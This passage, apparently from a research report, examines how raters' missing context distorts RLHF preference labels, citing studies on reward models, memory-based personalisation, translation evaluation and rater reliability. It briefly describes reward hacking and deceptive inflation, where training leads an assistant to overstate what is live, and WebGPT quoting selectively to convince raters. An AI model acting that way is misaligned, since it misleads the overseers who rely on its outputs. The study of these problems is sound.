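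Models also assume a particular kind of user when they lack context. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different people. The answers were better suited to people with a basic understanding of the topic than to experts, and they suited Western, middle-to-high-income and young or middle-aged users best. Human ratings of a small sample correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the finding about income is the least reliable. A rater who imagines the same typical user as the model would have no reason to mark such an answer down.

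### What raters disagree about

If raters fill the gaps in a request differently, some of their disagreements should come from the request and not from carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such causes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of human judgments in which most requests came from real users. Four people judged each pair of answers in MultiPref, and three to five judged each pair in HelpSteer2. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did.

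They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded why the raters might have disagreed:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals that differ in manner | 20% | 0% |
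| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |

A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The samples were small, and the researchers inferred the raters' reasons from the text and agreed only moderately on the causes. Even so, they estimate that individual preferences played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements.

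The category for underspecified requests covers only cases where the two answers interpret the request differently. For example, when a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one answer describes the server while the other imitates its command line. The right length, format and technical level often depend on user context too, and Malaviya and colleagues' follow-up questions cover these. A rater who is told that the user is a beginner who wants two sentences need not rely on their own taste in explanations. Context would help less with disagreements about errors or about when an assistant should refuse, where raters need knowledge or a shared standard. Zhang and colleagues did not test which disagreements would disappear if raters knew more about the user.

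Developers often combine the labels for a pair by majority vote, which discards the minority's view before training starts. Zhang and colleagues found that training on every label separately did not solve the problem. They tested whether small differences in a reward model's scores could identify the pairs with strong disagreement, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The team's own reward models, trained to predict a range of scores for each answer, scored between 0.58 and 0.65.

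Autoraters similarly picked a winner for most pairs, even when people disagreed. On MultiPref, an autorater picked a winner for 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. The autorater also scored answers that covered several readings of an unclear request higher than answers that asked the user what they meant, with averages of 8.5 and 6.9 out of 10.

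### How a reward model combines different users

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what standard training does with such labels. It defines hidden context as any information that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater may know this information. For example, users who rate their own conversations know why they asked, but their reasons are hidden context if the training data contain only the request, the two answers and the choice. Hidden context can also be the rater's guess about the user, their own taste, or the standard they applied.

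The reward model has to give each answer one score, even though the answer's value varies with the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule:

BC(a) = (1/n) × sum over all answers b of p(a, b)

Here n is the number of possible answers to the request, and p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. An answer's comparison with itself counts as one half. The Borda count is therefore an answer's average win rate against all n answers.

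The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. When the training loss is at its minimum, the win rates the model predicts for an answer must add up to the same total as its observed win rates, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores. The predicted total rises with the answer's own score, so an answer with a higher observed total must have a higher score.

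When this context is missing, preference feedback can produce a result that serves most users badly. Suppose that many people ask an assistant to clean up their release notes. Of these users, 60% are writing for customers and 40% for engineers, but their requests don't say which. The possible drafts are one in plain English, one with full technical detail, and a copy of the technical draft with some entries missing. Each label comes from one of these users, or from a rater imagining one, who always picks the draft that is more valuable to that user.

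| Draft | Value if readers are customers (60%) | Value if readers are engineers (40%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Technical | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| Incomplete technical | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.30 |

The plain draft beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons and has the highest average value, but the reward model gives the technical draft the highest score. The technical draft wins only 40% of its comparisons with the plain draft, but it wins all of its comparisons with the incomplete copy, because even people who have little use for either prefer the complete one. Its Borda count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.63, against (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.57, for the plain draft. Reinforcement learning would then teach the assistant to write technical notes for everyone, even though these are worth 1 point out of 10 to the majority.

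Fitting the standard choice model to these win rates puts the technical draft about 0.3 points above the plain one. The reward model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer the technical draft, although 60% chose the plain one. The plain draft would have scored higher if the data had included only those two drafts, but adding a third draft that is worse than the technical one for every user reversed the order.

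Raters who understood this could gain by lying. If the people with customer readers claimed to prefer the incomplete draft to the complete one, the technical draft's Borda count would fall to 0.43, and the plain draft would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known property of Borda voting.

With only two possible answers, the majority's preference always wins, which can harm the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, but the low-income applicants badly need this information. A label records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave the grant out. They also prove that when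 context is hidden, no method can always recover each answer's average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels.

Hidden context can be harmless. If it only adds random noise to each answer's value, drawn independently from the same distribution, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average value. A rater's lapses of attention might work roughly like this, but facts about the user usually don't, because they favour particular answers.

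*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes from voting theory that training of this kind can pass over an answer that beats every rival head to head. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that the comparison with elections is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast number of related answers and changes as developers collect more data. Real training pairs are also not drawn uniformly at random from all possible answers. The theorem is therefore an idealization, but because its result depends on the rival answers, developers have a practical reason to care about which pairs they show to raters.

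Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on real data, where the hidden context was the standard raters applied. In a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The team trained reward models on each half and on both together. The combined model had no information about which standard had produced each label. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into producing harmful content. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the combined one in 25%.

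Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of values for each answer, so that a wide distribution signals hidden context. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced the jailbreak rate to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary combined model. Scoring this way helps avoid answers that some raters consider terrible. In the release-notes example, the predicted distribution would show that people disagree about the plain draft, but not whether the current user's readers are customers or engineers.

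### Putting the context into the reward model

Pitis and colleagues propose making the context explicit. A developer first identifies the context, such as "the readers are customers", and then asks which answer is better in that context. A reward model that receives the context as input can score the plain draft high for one user and low for another. A developer who needs a single verdict for a mixed group can then choose how to combine the scores, for example by averaging them, instead of getting the Borda count by default.

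Making the context explicit splits the reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers, c the true context, and ĉ the context that the developer or model guessed. A hat on Δ marks the reward model's estimate. Then:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the reward model would make given the true context. The second is the change in its estimate caused by a wrong guess about the context. In the coffee example, for a user with high blood pressure, the praise is worth four points less than the warning. A reward model might estimate this gap at 3.5 points when its input includes the blood pressure, an error of 0.5. If it instead treats the user as healthy and estimates that the praise is one point better, the wrong guess adds 4.5 points of error. The developer of such a model would gain more from finding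 out who asked than from collecting more labels.

The approach only works if reward models use context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the same prompt and answers, but their contexts reverse which answer is preferred. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, a student in a nutrition class should get the answer with nutritional facts, and a student preparing for a business competition should get the one about sales. A reward model that doesn't see the context can do no better than chance. In a small check, people chose the intended answer at least 95% of the time.

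GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when the context was a short criterion, but only 75% when it was a description of the user's situation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 87% and 75% on the same two tasks, and further training on examples of this kind raised its scores to 98.5% and 96%. Part of this gain reflects practice on the same type of example, but the model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 79% on a separate dataset where system prompts supplied the context.

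Results were less encouraging when Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to prefer bad answers, which should have reversed the usual preferences. One 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still chose the ordinarily better answer 87% of the time on one dataset. The newly trained reward model did so 29% of the time, so it mostly followed the instruction.

Guessed context helped little on real human judgments. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from the prompt and the two answers, the trained reward model's agreement with users rose from 77% to 78%. Agreement rose to 91% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen. That context contains a clue to the label, so 91% is not a fair measure of accuracy. The figure does suggest how much better a reward model could do with the right context, which GPT-4 mostly failed to guess from the prompt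 and answers alone.

A few earlier choices by the same user may reveal more. The researchers wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each of those users would. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to reconstruct each profile from a sample of those choices, and gave the reconstruction to the reward model. The reward model's accuracy on other prompts was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, 76% with one based on 32 choices, and 80% with the original profile. For one of the five users, 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53% to 61%. The users were simulated and each kept to one profile, whereas real people want different things on different occasions.

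### When a stored preference should shape the answer

Assistants with memory already keep profiles of their users and add information from them to later conversations. This supplies some of the missing user context, but a true fact about the user may not be a good guide to the current request. A user who likes jokes in everyday chat probably does not want them in a letter to a court.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) tested ten models on formal messages of this sort. It combined ten invented user profiles with 39 tasks, such as explaining a rental history to a tenant-screening company. Each profile contained five preferences about how the assistant should write and many facts about the user. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each preference suited each task, and the team kept only the cases where all three agreed. An autorater then checked which preferences appeared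 in the models' messages.

Gemini 3 Pro followed 89% of the preferences that suited the task and 86% of those that did not. GPT-5.2 was the best at distinguishing between them, but it still followed 41% of the unsuitable preferences, compared with 87% of the suitable ones. One message presented a legal dispute as a school newsletter, and another addressed a bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". All ten models could list the stored preferences perfectly, so forgetting them does not explain the failures.

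When told to apply preferences only where appropriate, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable ones 13% of the time instead of 86%, while its rate for suitable ones fell by only 4 points. GPT-5.2's rate for unsuitable preferences fell from 41% to 22%. One extra instruction therefore removed much of the problem in this test, although the test used only clear cases.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on everyday choices where the circumstances only imply that a preference should be set aside. Each of its 1,227 test items combines one stored preference and one request with two situations, one where the assistant should follow the preference and one where it should set it aside. Models either selected one of four prepared replies or wrote their own. They succeeded on an item only if they handled both situations correctly.

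| Model | Success when selecting a reply | Success when writing a reply | Followed the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

In one item, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In the second situation, the user's wristband has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the prepared reply that recommended the urn coffee. But when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee later at another shop.

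The scoring rules for selected and written replies differ, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. Lu and colleagues also excluded written replies that offered one option for each case, such as one drink if the user is alone and another if not, though some users would find such a reply helpful. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and an autorater scored the written replies. A stricter instruction helped less than in Yoon and colleagues' test, raising GPT-6 Astra's success with written replies from 18% to 27%. The model still followed the preference in both replies for 54% of items.

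A filter that passes on only relevant memories would not solve this. When Lu and colleagues tried one, it marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of items. A taste in coffee is relevant to any coffee order, even when the user cannot afford to follow it.

Raters also need to know the situation. When Lu and colleagues removed it from the prompt, the models' selections no longer distinguished between the two cases, because the prompt gave no way to tell them apart. A rater who saw the user's profile but not the situation would have the same problem, and might well reward the reply that followed the profile. Yoon and colleagues suspect that current training rewards models for following preferences and gives little practice in withholding them, but neither team tested how training affects this behaviour.

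## Which labels can be trusted from raters who lack the context

A rater who has never opened the team's repository can still correctly reject a draft of the release notes if its sentences are garbled. In other comparisons, lacking a single fact leads the rater to choose the wrong draft. The usual choice rule shows how to tell these cases apart.

### When missing facts cannot change the order

Let c stand for the facts the rater lacks, and D(c) for the number of points by which output A is better than output B if those facts are c. The rater gives each possibility a probability b(c) and therefore expects a difference of

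E[D] = sum over all c of b(c) × D(c)

The rater favours A if E[D] is positive and B if it is negative, so the label tends to be right when E[D] has the same sign as the true difference.

In one case, a developer can trust the label without knowing what the rater believes. Suppose D(c), which measures how much better A is than B in context c, has the same sign for every context the rater considers possible, and the true context is among them. E[D] then has that sign too, because a weighted average of numbers with the same sign keeps that sign. The missing facts may change how much better one response is, but not which one is better. If even one possible context reverses the order, some beliefs will produce the wrong label.

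In the release-notes example, the raters don't know whether bulk export will be live on Friday. If it isn't, a draft that announces it loses four points. Drafts A and B are the same as before: A announces bulk export and B doesn't. Draft C is a copy of A with several garbled sentences. Draft D is short and plain like B, but it announces bulk export and lists some features twice.

| Comparison | Difference if export is live | Difference if export is off | Expected by a rater who thinks 50% live | Expected by a rater who thinks 90% live |
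|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| A minus C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B minus D | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 |

Bulk export is in fact off. Both raters still order A and C correctly, and B and D too, but they get A and B wrong. If a rater thinks export is live with probability p, A's expected advantage over B is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, so the rater favours the better draft, B, only if p is below 25%. Few people who had just read about the feature in release notes would put p that low.

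The second rater underestimates B's lead over D, expecting 1.4 points when the true lead is 5, but the correct order may be enough for training. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori et al., 2026) proves that training improves a policy if the reward ranks outputs correctly.

A rater's ranking is most trustworthy when the rater can check the output without the missing context. A program that crashes on its first line is bad whatever the user wanted it for, and D's repeated entries are a fault for any reader. But the visible fault has to outweigh anything the missing facts could add. Draft A's jargon is also visible, but a rater who believes in bulk export will forgive it.

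Missing facts also do no harm when they affect both outputs equally. A and C both announce bulk export, so if that feature is off, both lose four points and the difference between their scores stays the same.

When facts the rater doesn't know could reverse the order, the rater has to guess, and the labels are only as accurate as the guess. A calibrated rater's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Suppose the same choice between a draft like A and a draft like B comes up in 100 jobs, and the feature is live in 40 of them. A calibrated rater expects A to be 0.6 points better (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1) and favours it every time, even though B is the better draft in 60 of the jobs. These labels suit an assistant that knows no more than the rater, because always choosing A gives the highest average value. An assistant that has read the repository could choose correctly in each job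 and gain another 0.6 points on average, but these labels would teach it to ignore what it had read.

### Why sound labels can fail after training

Whether raters' expectations are calibrated depends on the model whose outputs they are rating. Suppose 90% of the features an assistant announces are live. Raters who assume this expect a draft like A to be 2.6 points better, which is correct on average. They therefore favor drafts that announce more features, and training on their labels pushes the assistant to announce more, including features the team has finished but not released. If only 20% of the announced features are live by the end of training, drafts like A are 0.2 points worse on average, but raters who haven't noticed the change still expect them to be 2.6 points better. Lang and colleagues' deceptive-inflation theorem describes where this process can end.

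The pairs also change between rounds, because training on the labels removes faults that raters can see, such as the garbled sentences in draft C. More of the later comparisons then depend on facts that raters cannot see. Checking the first-round labels therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of the third-round labels.

### Translations judged by sentence and by document

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their machine translation system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did, based on scores that bilingual crowd workers gave to single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the system's remaining errors were ones nobody could spot in a single sentence.

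They had professional translators choose between Hassan and colleagues' own human and machine translations, sometimes of one sentence and sometimes of a whole article of about eight sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese text and judged which version conveyed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English and judged which version was better English.

| Question | What the rater saw | Chose the human version (ties excluded) | Chose the machine version (ties included) |
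|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | One sentence | 86 of 189 (46%) | 50% |
| Meaning | Whole article | 104 of 178 (58%) | 37% |
| English | One sentence | 106 of 172 (62%) | 32% |
| English | Whole article | 99 of 143 (69%) | 22% |

Raters who judged meaning from single sentences showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations, as in Hassan and colleagues' study, but raters who saw whole articles significantly preferred the human version. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only one sentence could not tell that the name was inconsistent.

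Läubli and colleagues assumed that the human translations were better, and the whole-article labels are more accurate only if that is true. Their raters also agreed only weakly with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.13 and 0.32.

The machine in that study translated each sentence separately, whereas many current language models read the whole document. Seeing the document still matters, according to *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* (2025). Professional translators who had the full documents preferred each commercial system on a similar number of passages, but the difference between the systems was clearer over whole documents.

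A more recent experiment found that showing raters the document may not be enough. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) collected 18,420 judgments of English-to-Korean translations from ten professional translators. The translators scored each passage out of 100 in three settings, which were by itself, in a document translated by a single system, and in a document stitched together from several systems' translations. Passages averaged 86.9 in stitched documents and 86.1 in single-system ones, even though stitched documents should score lower because names and levels of politeness can change from one passage to the next. Isolated passages averaged 85.6.

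When Kim and colleagues showed three raters matched passages and asked which one was the work of a single translator, the raters chose the coherent one 87% of the time. But the scoring form had raters score one passage at a time, and a document's score was the average of its passages' scores, so a rater who noticed that a name had changed had no obvious place to record it. Läubli and colleagues may have found an effect because their raters gave one verdict on the whole article. The two experiments also differ in language, system quality and the use of scores rather than choices, so this explanation is not certain.

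### Conversations judged with none, some or all of the history

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) found that giving raters more context does not always make them agree more. It would if missing context caused only random error. The study used 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and Mechanical Turk workers judged one of the recommender's replies in each. Different groups saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation, and three workers judged each reply in each condition.

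Workers judged relevance by deciding whether the recommended film matched the user's request. They rated the reply's usefulness on a three-point scale, and for this rating they also saw the user's next message.

| Earlier conversation shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily, but agreement on usefulness was lowest with the full conversation. Siro and colleagues explain this with cases where the history conflicts with the user's next message. For example, the recommender suggests a film the user has already seen, and the user then says they will watch it. Workers who saw only the user's friendly reply could decide easily, while those who had read the whole conversation had to weigh that reply against the history.

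The usefulness labels changed much more than the agreement did. Workers who saw no history and workers who saw all of it gave the same label to only about 15% of the replies. If each reply has one correct label, at least one group was wrong about 43% or more of the replies, even though kappa was above 0.5 in both groups. The percentages are rough because there were only about 40 replies, but the gap is too large for the small sample to explain.

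Workers with less context also gave more lenient ratings, apparently because they had no grounds for complaint. This leniency could reverse a preference label if it raises one answer's rating more than the other's. It probably favours the answer that ignored the earlier conversation, because the rater can't see that answer's faults.

Siro and colleagues also tried giving workers no history except the first message in which the user stated a preference. Agreement between workers (kappa) was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with the full conversation. With summaries written by GPT-4, it was lower, at 0.60 and 0.63. Users in this dataset tend to keep one preference throughout, which suits showing workers a single early message. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the users and warn that the label workers agreed on may not always have been the most accurate.

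### Offensive language with and without the author's dialect

In the translation and conversation experiments, raters lacked the text before or after what they judged. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) varied what raters knew about the author. It studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find rude are ordinary or friendly. Separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers labeled a sample of 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its dialect, as estimated by software, and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race.

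When asked whether a tweet in the dialect could offend anyone, workers said "yes" 42.5% of the time with only the text, 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. When asked whether the tweet offended them, they said "yes" 26.9% of the time with only the text, 23.2% when they knew the dialect and 18.0% when they considered race. On this second question, only the effect of considering race was statistically significant.

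The missing fact made tweets in African American English look worse, so a rater comparing one of them with a tweet in another dialect could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. Models learned the same error from earlier datasets that workers had labeled without this information. One classifier labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the dialect more typical of white Americans.

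The priming groups received instructions as well as facts, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white. The experiment shows that the labels depend on information about the tweet's author, but not which group was right about any particular tweet.

### Maintainers who know the project

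Recent evidence about insiders comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR staff reviewed the agents' work by hand, looking at the core function, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality of the code. The agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable without further changes. Any programmer can see that tests are missing, but judging whether the documentation meets the project's standards requires knowing those standards.

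For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 code changes. AI agents had written the changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited test of coding ability. The projects were scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change and, if not, whether the main reason was that it failed at its core task, broke other code, or was too low in quality.

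Maintainers also make inconsistent decisions, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR reports results as a share of this baseline, so an agent with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. In ordinary work, a contributor could also revise a change after a first rejection.

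This comparison used automated tests in place of an outside rater. Nobody has yet published the more direct experiment, in which contractors and maintainers choose between the same two code changes. Acceptance also differs from preference, because a contractor could correctly prefer the better of two changes when a maintainer would reject both. But about half of the changes that pass the tests have faults that matter to a maintainer, and the tests can't rank two changes that both pass. A contractor who relied on the tests would have to choose on some other basis, such as which change looked tidier.

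### Why agreement is weak evidence

Raters who all lack the same fact can agree on the wrong label, and pooling their labels then makes the error more likely. If each rater independently picks the worse draft, A, 73% of the time, the majority of five such raters picks it 88% of the time.

This kind of pooling assumes that each rater's label is an unbiased draw from the preference of the whole population, which *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) calls the wisdom of the crowd. Even if this assumption holds for the release notes, pooling may not help. If nobody in the population knows that bulk export is off, the pooled labels accurately estimate a preference that is mistaken.

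Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether labels express a preference at all. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made up an opinion on the spot. They looked for signs of this in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by finding pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points for 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

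In PluriHarms, such errors skewed in one direction, which makes them matter more than if they cancelled out. Raters who were more consistent than the median rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The remaining raters were not necessarily right. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, which may account for part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters improves the reward model.

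They also point out that repeating a question to check a rater's consistency will not reveal that the rater is using the wrong standard. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own reading consistently for months. Agreement between raters will not reveal the mistake either if they all misread the instructions in the same way.

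Some training methods nevertheless infer reliability from the labels. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct, given the current model and how reliable each rater seems, then trains the model with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, similarly object to treating pairs that raters disagree on the same as pairs they agree on unanimously. These methods suit a group with a few careless raters. But if only two of ten raters have read the repository and know that bulk export is off, they will disagree with the consensus, and these methods may well rate those two as unreliable.

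### Weighting labels by what the rater knows

Another option is to use outside information about what each rater knows. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes changing the usual choice model to account for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences, given gaps in their knowledge and other limits. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models built with existing methods did.

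A simple version would multiply β by a knowledge weight w, between 0 and 1:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w × β × (V(A) − V(B)))

Suppose draft B is one point better than draft A. Half of the labels come from informed raters, who pick B 73% of the time, and half from uninformed raters, who pick A 73% of the time. With equal weights, the labels cancel out and the reward model gives both drafts the same score. With w = 1 for informed raters and w = 0.1 for uninformed ones, the reward model scores B about 0.9 points higher, which is close to the true difference.

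The result is very different if every label comes from uninformed raters. In the formula, a low weight means noisy choices, so a 73% majority among these raters implies a very large difference, and the reward model puts A ahead by ten points. Applying the weight to the labels' influence on training instead of to β would cut A's lead to one point but not remove it. Down-weighting therefore works only if some informed raters have labeled the same kind of pair.

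Uninformed raters often make systematic errors rather than random ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a rater's ability with a single parameter, β, which runs from 0 for random labels to infinity for perfect ones. A rater who wrongly believes that bulk export is live falls outside that scale, because greater care makes their labels worse than random. Lang and Forré avoid this problem by modeling what the rater believes as well as how much they know, but the developer then has to find out what those beliefs are.

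### Counting reversals

A developer can measure how much missing context affects labels by having raters label a sample of pairs with and without it, then counting the pairs for which the preferred output changes. Comparing overall win rates can miss these changes, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. This may have happened when Malaviya and colleagues showed raters the user's circumstances.

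Some verdicts will change by chance, since two raters with the same information also disagree. The developer therefore needs a second set of labels from the same condition to measure ordinary disagreement. Let a be the agreement between two raters with the same information, and x the share of pairs on which a rater with the context and a rater without it disagree. If raters are equally consistent in both conditions and on all pairs, the share of pairs whose order the context really reverses is

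r = (x − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

With a = 73%, as in WebGPT, ordinary disagreement is 27%. If raters with and without the context disagree on 35% of pairs, then r is 0.08/0.46, or about 17%. Even if the developer knew a exactly, the margin of error for r would be about 14 percentage points either way with 200 pairs, and about 6 with 1,000.

Different people should label the versions with and without context, because someone who has seen the context cannot forget it. Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence-level results of four raters who had also judged articles containing some of the same sentences. The form must also ask about whatever the context would reveal. Otherwise, the test may show no difference where raters could see one, as happened in the study by Kim and colleagues.

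Counting reversals separately for each type of task shows where the usual labels can be trusted. Reversals might be rare for questions about photosynthesis and common for edits to someone else's documents, and the developer could then pay to give raters context only where it changes their labels. Even where the count is low, labels may still be wrong because both groups lacked a relevant fact, such as a user's purpose that nobody wrote down. The count also applies only to the outputs in the sample, so the developer has to repeat the test on new outputs after each round of training.

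## Getting the context to the rater, or the question to someone who has it

A developer who finds that missing context often reverses labels can either give raters the context or ask someone who already has it. Attaching every file the model opened is seldom practical, because reading them could take hours per comparison. Researchers have therefore tried shorter aids, and in most of them a model writes or selects what the rater sees.

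### Citations

WebGPT's raters receive each answer with extracts from the web pages behind it. While browsing, the model can issue a command to quote a passage from the current page, and the system stores the passage with the page's title and domain name. The model later writes its answer from the question and the stored passages. The reward model also receives the answer with these passages.

Nakano and colleagues argue that judging whether a source supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write clear instructions for the first task, which helps raters agree. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to answers that people had written with the same browser. That result shows how good the answers looked to raters, but not how many errors the citations helped them catch. The team did not directly test whether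 WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, because raters struggled to spot subtle inventions.

The method also rewards the model for quoting whatever raters will find convincing, even if the quotes misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

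In the release-notes example, the assistant could support draft A by accurately quoting the repository entry that records the completion of bulk export. The rater still wouldn't see the setting that switches the feature off. A rater who took the quotation as evidence that export is live would favour draft A even more strongly, although draft B is better. But the quotation should not change the rater's belief about whether export is live, because the team finished the feature either way and an assistant arguing for draft A could have quoted the same entry.

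### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels that its raters had not read. A program cuts the book into chunks, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarises each group. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book. The model also receives earlier summaries from the same level, which cover the story so far.

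To train a model to summarize books, Wu and colleagues had raters compare two summaries of the same input. At the lowest level, the input is a passage from the book. At higher levels, it is a series of model-written summaries, and raters judge the new summaries only against those. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the researchers estimate that labels from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much each.

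For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5, but its average score was far below that of the human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any individual step. A summary can be faithful to an input that is already wrong or incomplete. If each of four levels keeps an important detail nine times out of ten, the detail reaches the final summary 66% of the time.

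Some errors begin at the lowest level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater at the next level, who sees only the summary, has no reason to doubt that it was one.

A person with access to the whole tree of summaries can trace a suspicious statement back to the book, but this doesn't help them notice what the summary leaves out. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds through small details scattered across a book, each too minor for a chapter summary.

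### Critiques

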